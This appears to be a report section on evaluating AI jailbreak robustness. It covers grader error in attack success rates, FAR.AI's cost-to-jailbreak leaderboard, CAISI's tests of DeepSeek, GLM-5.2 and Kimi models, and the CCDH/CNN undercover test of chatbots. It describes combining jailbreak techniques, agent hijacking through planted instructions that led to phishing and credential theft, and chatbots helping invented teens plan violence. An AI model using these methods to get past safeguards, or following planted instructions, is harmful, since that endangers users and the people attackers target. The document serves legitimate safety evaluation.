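reported ASR = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

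Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is 10%, the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 22.5%. That is more than double the true rate, and 60% of the counted successes are false alarms.

If the grader makes these errors at the same rates on every model, the ranking stays the same. A second model with a true rate of 20% would score 30%, so the gap would shrink from 10 points to 7.5. The ranking can change when error rates differ between models. Suppose the grader catches only 70% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of its harmless ones. The second model then scores 18% and looks safer than the first, although it gives harmful help twice as often.

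A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still report different attack success rates for them when their true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

This happens with real models too. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their graders often graded Claude 2.1's refusals as harmful help, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same work, a rule-based grader gave a Claude Haiku model an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. A ChatGPT-based grader reversed the order, giving Haiku 64% and Sonnet 36%.

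Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the answers with three graders. The graders' scores differed most for attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The crudest grader, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave these attacks a 96.0% success rate. A classifier trained on human preferences gave them 62.7%. A language model that followed written instructions and checked how specific and convincing each answer was gave them 2.7%.

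The researchers looked at 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, though the crude grader had counted them as harmful help. But no grader was strictest in every case. The science-fiction attack had a success rate of 0% when graded by the classifier and 37.3% when graded by the language model.

Each extra try gives the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a false-alarm rate of only 1% would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 independent tries. A grader that seems accurate on single answers can therefore be too unreliable for a test that allows many tries.

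### Pricing a jailbreak

One way to account for the number of tries is to measure their cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. FAR.AI, where the researchers work, launched the leaderboard on 29 July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 through their developers' services, with filters in place. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and computer attacks. Each domain had 72 requests, half technical questions and half plainly malicious ones.

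The researchers checked their requests more carefully than Chu and colleagues had. Two subject experts reviewed each of the 180 technical requests, and the researchers revised those that could be read as innocent. The experts still disagreed about some requests on chemistry and explosives. The researchers also asked each of the four models whether each of the 360 requests was harmful. In all but one of the 1,440 cases, the model labelled the request harmful or refused to assess it.

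The team collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500.

Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team eliminated combinations in stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests. Timm and colleagues called a combination a universal jailbreak for a model if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

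Random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hand-picked combinations produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method produced any for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

To turn these counts into dollars, the researchers imagined an attacker who tests combinations one by one. The attacker tries each on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests. In outline,

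cost ≈ price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before one works

Suppose a query costs two cents, one combination in ten passes the first check, and one in a hundred is a universal jailbreak. The attacker spends 8 queries on every combination and about 95 more on a tenth of them, an average of 17.5 per combination. Testing a hundred combinations therefore takes 1,750 queries and costs $35. Timm and colleagues raise the estimate when the successful combinations are nearly identical, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

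By this method, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak in any domain was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs for each domain were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Computer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
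| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is a lower limit for cases where random search found nothing. If a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations, the researchers are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. The limit depends on how much they tested, so it can't be used to judge whether Claude or GPT is stronger.

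FAR.AI's launch statement describes a spread of "over a hundredfold" in the cost of getting help with chemical, biological or computer attacks, but the biology results showed no spread because the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Filters probably explain much of this. The developers' services blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before they reached the model, even when the requests contained no jailbreak. For chemistry requests, Gemini's and GPT's services blocked less than 3%.

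The report also sets a pass mark, which FAR.AI calls its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets usable help in the five domains. The standard leaves out many attacks, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. If a model fails, its developer has not caught up with defences that rivals already use and have described publicly, such as separate filters on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning. A pass mark gives developers a clearer goal than a ranking does, because every developer can pass regardless of how its rivals perform.

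### What a cost estimate repairs, and what it leaves open

A cost estimate accounts for the number of tries. A tester who tries more combinations finds more jailbreaks but also spends more, so extra effort does not automatically make a model look worse. The 75% threshold also limits the effect of false alarms, because a combination that never worked would need false alarms on 54 of 72 requests to count as universal.

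The bar offers less protection against harmful answers that the graders miss. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic graders against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of the harmful answers, so a jailbreak that worked every time might score only 67%.

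The team recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so some jailbreaks must produce answers that the graders catch more reliably. The team recorded none on the newer models, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Timm and colleagues reported the graders' errors for each model separately, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The graders missed 24.7% of harmful answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% from xAI's Grok 4.3. These rates are almost equal, so missed answers probably do not explain the gap between the two models. Human reviewers found no harmful answers among the 200 they checked from Claude and GPT models. This supports those models' high ranking, but without any harmful answers to check, the reviewers could not measure how often the graders would miss one from these models.

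The dollar figures depend on more than safeguards. If xAI doubled its prices, Grok would cost twice as much to jailbreak but be no safer. Price probably does not account for most of the gap between Grok and Gemini, since random search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok and the costs differed by a factor of 4.8. The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the attacker's time and the risk that the company will notice and close the account. Timm and colleagues therefore treat them as a guide to relative difficulty.

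They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, because these cost much more to run. Such attacks tend to be most useful against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop working. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the two models at the top.

A low cost also doesn't show how much harm a jailbreak could do. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale that would help measure harm. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Cost and ASR partly cover breadth and ease of use, but neither measures the ability an attacker gains.

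A developer could also top the leaderboard by blocking every question about biology or chemistry, including those from students and doctors. Anthropic's service blocked all 360 test requests before they reached Claude Fable 5, and the leaderboard does not show how many harmless questions the service would also block. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. Part of the index tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

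### Do rankings survive a change of method?

Percentages from different tests are rarely comparable, but a ranking could still be reliable if most tests put the models in the same order. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can help check this, because it tested many developers' models with and without attacks. It compared 18 models on six categories of harmful content, such as privacy violations and hate speech. Most of the researchers work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

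They sent the requests directly, then again inside five well-known jailbreaks from a public collection, and used GPT-4o as the grader. The steps between the published rates imply 300 requests and 1,500 attacks per model. The results for eight of the models show how differently they responded:

| Model | Direct requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 0.27% |
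| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.33% | 1.73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | 4.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.33% | 30.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 built for long reasoning, came last in both columns. Tong and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning ability made it less safe, which is possible, but one pair of models cannot establish it. DeepSeek may also have given Speciale less safety training, and the same uncertainty applies to R1.

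Some models did better with the jailbreaks than without them. The jailbreaks are old and public, so developers have had time to train against them, and their wording may make a model more likely to refuse. The rates with jailbreaks also appear to be averages over all five, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked best, or none.

The two columns rank the 18 models quite differently. The rank correlation between them is only about 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Chance explains part of the difference, because 17 of the 18 models scored below 5% without an attack, and a single answer out of 300 could move a model several places.

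Changing the requests altered the models' ranking much less than adding the attacks did. Tong and colleagues used the same five jailbreaks with a separate set of requests about industries such as finance and healthcare. The rankings of the 18 models under attack on the two sets have a rank correlation of about 0.92. The main exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose ASR was 4.33% on the first set and 26.08% on the second.

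A third set of requests, about science, looks less reliable. Without any jailbreak, all 13 models tested had an ASR between 23% and 30%, and every model was above 50% on pharmacy questions. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary scientific questions can accidentally act as jailbreaks. But models from seven developers are unlikely to share almost exactly the same weakness. A simpler explanation is that many of the requests had legitimate answers, as with Chu and colleagues' questions about dating apps, or that the grader marked some harmless answers as harmful.

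Changing the grader can shift attack success rates a long way without changing the order of the models. Averaged over the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried, the crude grader gave Vicuna 87%, Qwen3 74% and Llama 2 45%. The classifier gave them 28%, 18% and 15%, and the language-model grader gave them 47%, 23% and 10%. The order does not always hold, as the reversal between the two Claude models shows, but averaging over several attacks probably helps preserve it, because a grader's trouble with one style of answer then has less effect on the result.

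FAR.AI's ranking was also stable when the researchers changed their assumptions. If the attacker skips the quick first check and tests every combination in full, the costs for Grok and Gemini rise about five to eleven times, but Grok remains cheaper to attack in every domain where both have a price. The order of the domains is less stable, since Gemini's cheapest domain is chemistry with the quick check and explosives without it.

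These variations all used FAR.AI's own data, so agreement with an outside tester is better evidence. In August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) added the same Claude and Grok models to its security ranking, which uses a different method. Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

Rankings are less dependable in the middle. When Conley and Chang switched from single messages to longer conversations, the ASRs of eight of their 15 models changed by more than 15 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's rose by more than 54 points, while those of all three Amazon Nova models fell. Claude Opus 4.5 still did well, although its rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2%. A developer whose model ranks near the middle may therefore be able to improve its position by pointing to a different test, which takes less work than improving the model.

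## Government laboratory comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compares Chinese models with American ones because the Trump administration told it to. The Department of Commerce formed the centre by reorganising the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would lead evaluations of American and "adversary" AI systems, look for weaknesses and backdoors in foreign ones, and study how widely people use them. The department also told CAISI to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". Unlike security firms, which benefit when every model looks weak, a department with that goal benefits when Chinese models look weaker than American ones.

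President Trump's AI Action Plan gave a more specific order, to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). The quoted passage does not mention jailbreaks, but CAISI's wider mandate covers security. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

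### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's first large comparison tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Most of the 19 tests measured performance, but CAISI also tested the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, and whether they repeated Chinese government narratives.

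For the jailbreak test, CAISI combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. According to NIST's summary, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The summary does not give the number of requests, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this wide, even in a small test. If CAISI had used only 20 requests, for example, chance alone would produce a split of 19 responses from R1-0528 to 2 from an American model less than once in a million times.

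The choice of jailbreak, which the summary does not specify, could matter more. If it was a common technique that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to resist and DeepSeek had not, a newer one might have narrowed the gap. But other tests point to the same weakness. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes DeepSeek's language models as robust against direct harmful requests but vulnerable to jailbreaks. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1 gave a similar result.

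In the hijacking test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details.

A multiple of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, so it does not show how often the attacks worked. Press accounts give some of the rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model produced them in none. Both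 gaps are large in absolute terms, so the multiple of 12 is not based on only a few rare failures.

The result applies to the kinds of hijacking CAISI tested. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested a different kind of attack on newer models, and the attack succeeded slightly more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (89.6%) than against DeepSeek-V4-Pro (84.1%).

CAISI's choice of models favored DeepSeek in one way and the American models in another. It based its headline figures on DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 would have compared even less well. Enkrypt AI had done the opposite, picking the rivals that made R1 look worst. But CAISI took all four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It left out xAI's Grok, as the government technology news site MeriTalk noted, along with Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Cisco had found that January that Llama was about as easy to jailbreak as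 R1, and in FAR.AI's later test, Grok and Gemini were much easier to jailbreak than the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The evaluation is therefore good evidence about DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, but weak evidence about Chinese and American models in general.

### The 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only ability and cost, not safeguards (CAISI 2026). It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Evidence on whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved since 2025 has to come from other tests, such as FAR.AI's, which found that simple attacks on V4 Pro almost always worked.

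CAISI resumed testing safeguards in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Z.ai had published no results on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards, so customers could not compare CAISI's findings with the developer's.

CAISI's 30 cyber requests covered activities such as sabotage, building attack code and evading common defences, and each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI included the purpose because attackers and defenders ask many of the same technical questions, and a model cannot tell which is asking unless the user reveals a purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, both when CAISI asked directly and when CAISI used the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in the model's answers.

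Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks can inflate the measured success rate through luck. Suppose every jailbreak would succeed on 10% of requests in the long run. On a set of 30 requests, a typical jailbreak would succeed three times, but if the results were independent, the luckiest of the 30 would succeed almost seven times on average, or about 22%. For its hijacking tests, CAISI avoided this problem by choosing attacks on one set of scenarios and scoring them on another. It does not describe such a split for the cyber requests. Any such error would make GLM-5.2 look easier to jailbreak than it is, so it cannot explain the model's good result.

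GLM-5.2 behaved very differently as an agent. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, a public test built around known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its filters stopped the work. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused 30% of such tasks would have only about a 3% chance of refusing none of the ten.

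The exploit tasks are probably a better guide to what a competent attacker could get from a model, because such an attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the user states no such purpose. But security researchers also build exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refused all this work would be less useful to defenders. The harm also depends on how skilled the model is. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the possible milestones on the full ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

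In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer would count against a model as much as a dangerous one.

The hijacking tests used a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI combined four malicious goals with three places to hide the attacker's instructions and chose the best of 31 public attacks for each combination. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

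A perfect score against public attacks may only mean that a developer has trained its model to resist them. CAISI warned in an earlier post about hijacking that a new system can withstand every previously tested attack while real attackers probe it for new weaknesses. CAISI therefore also used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. CAISI ran the search five times per model, always with the same malicious goal and with the attack hidden in the same place, so the models' ranking might change with other goals.

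### Downloaded models against deployed ones

CAISI measured ability for the GLM-5.2 report using versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, because filters would have blocked some of the work. It measured safeguards and hijacking by comparing American models with their filters on to downloaded Chinese models with no filters. Whether that is a fair comparison of safeguards depends on what the reader is trying to decide.

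| Decision | Suitable comparison | What CAISI's set-up shows |
|---|---|---|
| A government asks which models help attackers most | Open-weight models as downloaded, closed models with their filters | A minimum for the open-weight models, because attackers can also remove the refusals |
| A business chooses between running an open-weight model itself and paying for a closed one | The same | A fair comparison if the business adds no filters |
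| A person chooses between the companies' own chatbots | Both with filters | Possibly too large a gap |
| A researcher asks which company trained its model better | Both without filters | A mixture of training and filters |

In DeepSeek's own tests, filters cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 86% to 4%. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that, with each service's filters on, R1 rejected 79.8% of the jailbreak requests and OpenAI's o1 rejected 87.3%. A customer comparing the two services would have seen a modest gap, but a business that downloaded R1 and added no filters would have had much weaker protection against jailbreaks than o1's service provided. An outside test of the Chinese companies' services would be more convincing than a developer's figures about its own system, but CAISI did not query those services or the versions of Chinese models hosted by outside companies.

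Filters may account for much of the biology gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models. In FAR.AI's test, the American companies' filters stopped most biology requests before they reached the model. CAISI could measure the filters' effect by putting the same biology questions to the versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters, which it had already used to measure ability. The remaining gap would mainly reflect how the companies trained their models.

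CAISI ran the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 without any added filters, so filters cannot explain why GLM-5.2 appeared harder to hijack and jailbreak than the other two.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek probably had a similar imbalance. CAISI could run the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss locally because their weights are public. It must have reached GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4 through company systems, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of those models. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran all the models locally, but this must be wrong for those three. NIST's summary does not specify whether filters were on.

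Including gpt-oss helps show whether the set-up could explain the result, because CAISI could download and run it just like a DeepSeek model. If the 8% for the American models is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, and that only if the three closed models refused everything. Even 32% would be far below R1-0528's 94%, so the lack of filters could not account for most of the gap. This bound would not apply if CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average.

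In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a more capable model from Moonshot AI. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or other offensive operations. This finding could also mislead readers, because there is no American result to compare it with. They ran the American closed models with filters disabled to measure ability, and the finding does not show that an American model without filters would have refused.

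### Political uses of the results

NIST announced the 2025 evaluation with a statement from Lutnick, who called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more careful, writing that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model", as MeriTalk noted, and that its measures have known limitations. Lutnick also warned against relying on "foreign AI", but all the foreign models in the evaluation came from one Chinese company, so the results cannot be used to judge models from other countries or other Chinese companies.

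Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes models without refusals and so has a stake in how people regard open-weight models. He did not dispute that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, but attributed this to less spending on safety training. He also argued that CAISI should have included other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and early American models such as GPT-3.

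CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, although Hartford said it had not. He considered gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak. That would conflict with a low American average if the average included gpt-oss, but he may have had a different attack in mind. His point about Llama is stronger, because Cisco's results suggest that including Llama would have narrowed the gap. A comparison with GPT-3 would have shown how quickly American developers improved, but it would not have helped someone choosing a model in 2025.

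Hartford also objected that outsiders cannot reproduce results from CAISI's private tests. This is a real drawback, because readers have to rely on CAISI's honesty. But private tests are harder to game, because developers cannot train on the questions. CAISI could reduce the problem by letting independent researchers check the questions and answers in confidence.

Hartford's central and most useful objection concerned privacy. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to servers in China, but people can run the downloaded model without sending data to anyone. Hartford accused NIST of blurring the app and the downloaded model by counting downloads while warning about national security. The jailbreak and hijacking results do apply to downloaded models, but they are not evidence that those models spy on their users, and NIST's summary does not claim that the models do so.

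Supporters mostly defended the conclusions and said less about the methods. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one saying that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models. In June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) praised CAISI for publishing security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that developers and businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He also described its staff as experts whom American AI companies trust.

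CAISI's later work gives better reason to trust its measurements, because some of the results favoured the Chinese developers. In 2025 CAISI had found that an American model cost 35% less to use than the best DeepSeek model of similar performance. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It had also committed to its overall set of tests in advance, so it could not drop results it disliked. It then found GLM-5.2 fairly resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking. CAISI published its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without a statement from Lutnick. None of this rules out political influence on which models CAISI tests, but it makes deliberate distortion of the results less likely.

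The administration's influence on publication is easier to see. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That month Budd asked Cairncross and another official in writing to let CAISI publish where possible. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still came out in July, but ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

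By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared officials would alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

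Censorship results had already disappeared from some of CAISI's reports. In December 2025, CAISI measured how closely Kimi K2 Thinking followed Chinese Communist Party talking points (CAISI, 2025). The GLM-5.2 report contains no such tests, although the AI Action Plan had asked for them. In his August 2026 letter, Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and why officials had blocked some of its reports. Budd and Khanna, who belong to opposing parties, both wanted more published comparisons with Chinese models.

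The US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed them, arguing that people should use excellent open-source models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report that compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers later had to remove at great public expense. It also found that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

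That may be true, since a developer could hide a backdoor that no standard test would trigger. But a good score will not reassure a legislator who takes this view. Z.ai could make GLM harder to jailbreak and still lose American customers to a ban, which weakens one commercial reason for a Chinese developer to improve its results.

### Results without names

Naming a model puts pressure on its developer, but government testers do not always name every model they test. UK AISI and CAISI named Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 throughout the text of their joint assessment, but mostly described the American models in general terms. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. Four publicly released closed models, none of them named in the text, had completed the whole attack in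 earlier tests, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

Anonymity can make private testing easier, because a company may share more with government researchers if it does not expect bad publicity. The developer still learns about its weaknesses and can fix them, but customers cannot choose the safer product and competitors cannot advertise a better result. GAO accepted the same trade-off in its covert test of chatbots.

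## Undercover tests of consumer chatbots by watchdogs, newsrooms and auditors

Watchdogs, newsrooms and GAO's auditors test chatbots by posing as ordinary users of the finished product. Their results therefore reflect both the model and all the safeguards the company has added, including filters, age settings and account suspensions.

This realism has drawbacks. Testers often have to hold each conversation by hand, so samples tend to be small. They can't see whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. They also write the script and decide how plainly the invented user reveals a harmful purpose. A chatbot can easily refuse a user who announces a violent plan, but almost any chatbot could miss subtle hints of one.

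### Ten chatbots and two invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN published a test called *Killer Apps* on 11 March 2026. Their researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, who seemed to be planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots tested: Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI, Perplexity, Replika and Snapchat's My AI.

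The researchers wrote 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. According to thevergetoday's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026), the boy first showed signs of mental distress, then asked about past violence and finally about targets and weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the scripts also contained clues such as racist remarks, so the chatbots had grounds to suspect the user.

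Each scenario had four questions, and only the last two sought information an attacker could use, according to peq42's *AI chatbots help teen users plan shootings in new investigation*. The tests ran in November and December 2025 and produced 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot. The count per chatbot is consistent with the researchers running all 18 scenarios from both accounts and grading the last two answers in each conversation.

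ASIS International gives the assistance rates for Perplexity and Meta AI. The figures for DeepSeek and Claude come from SOFX, a security news site, and the ChatGPT figure comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. The limits in the table follow from these rates, since a chatbot can't both refuse and assist in the same answer.

| Chatbot | Assisted | Refused |
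|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% |
| Meta AI | 97% | At most 3% |
| DeepSeek | 96% | At most 4% |
| ChatGPT | 61% | At most 39% |
| Gemini, Copilot, Character.AI, Replika | More than half | Less than half |
| Snapchat My AI | Less than half | More than half |
| Claude | At most 32% | 68% |

With 72 answers, ChatGPT's rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because answers to the same scenario tend to be similar. If each of the 18 scenarios counted as a single observation, the margin would be about 23 points, which is still too small to explain the gap between Perplexity and Claude.

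The order of the bottom three is much less certain. Perplexity helped in all 72 answers, Meta AI in 70 and DeepSeek in 69. If DeepSeek and Perplexity differed only on the three answers where DeepSeek didn't help, the sign test used earlier for Cisco's results gives p = 0.25, so chance could easily have put Perplexity last.

CCDH's headline finding was that eight in ten chatbots were regularly willing to help, meaning they assisted in more than half of their answers. This threshold groups ChatGPT, which assisted in 61% of its answers, with Perplexity, which assisted in all of them. It also creates uneven incentives, because OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT out of that group by preventing eight more harmful answers out of 72, while Perplexity would have had to prevent 36.

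Claude had the best result, refusing in 49 of its 72 answers (68%). If each conversation had two graded answers, then between 12 and 23 of the 36 conversations, or one-third to about two-thirds, included at least one answer that was not a refusal. AI Productivity writes that Claude rejected assistance in 33 of 36 conversations. That figure can match the 68% only if it counts conversations with at least one refusal, because refusing both questions in 33 conversations would make 66 refusals.

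CCDH also recorded whether each chatbot discouraged the user. According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, this meant recognising the violent intent and warning about safety, morality or the law. Claude did this in 76% of its answers, more often than it refused, so it warned the user without refusing in at least six answers. Those six or more answers may have included both real help and replies too vague to be useful.

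Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. No other chatbot explicitly encouraged an attack, and CCDH called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe". Which chatbot did worst depends on the measure, since a parent might reasonably worry more about those seven answers than about another chatbot's higher rate of factual help.

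Press criticism did not always focus on the worst performers. Harici placed ChatGPT among the chatbots most willing to comply, although DeepSeek's rate was 35 points higher. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026) left Perplexity out of its headline, but IBTimes UK's headline included both Perplexity and Meta AI. Such tests may bring famous companies bad publicity wherever they rank, and a less famous company with a worse score can escape some of it.

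### Should a public address count as help?

CCDH and CNN counted giving out the office addresses of politicians as help, according to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026). Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union initiative, also lists maps and layouts of schools and political offices. Anyone can find much of this information with a search engine, and HarmBench was designed to exclude requests for information that is so easy to find.

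But the invented boys had given signs of planning violence before they asked. A receptionist who gives out an office address all day should still hesitate if the caller has just talked about hurting someone who works there. On this view, the test measures whether the chatbot connects the question with what the user said earlier, so it doesn't matter that the address is public.

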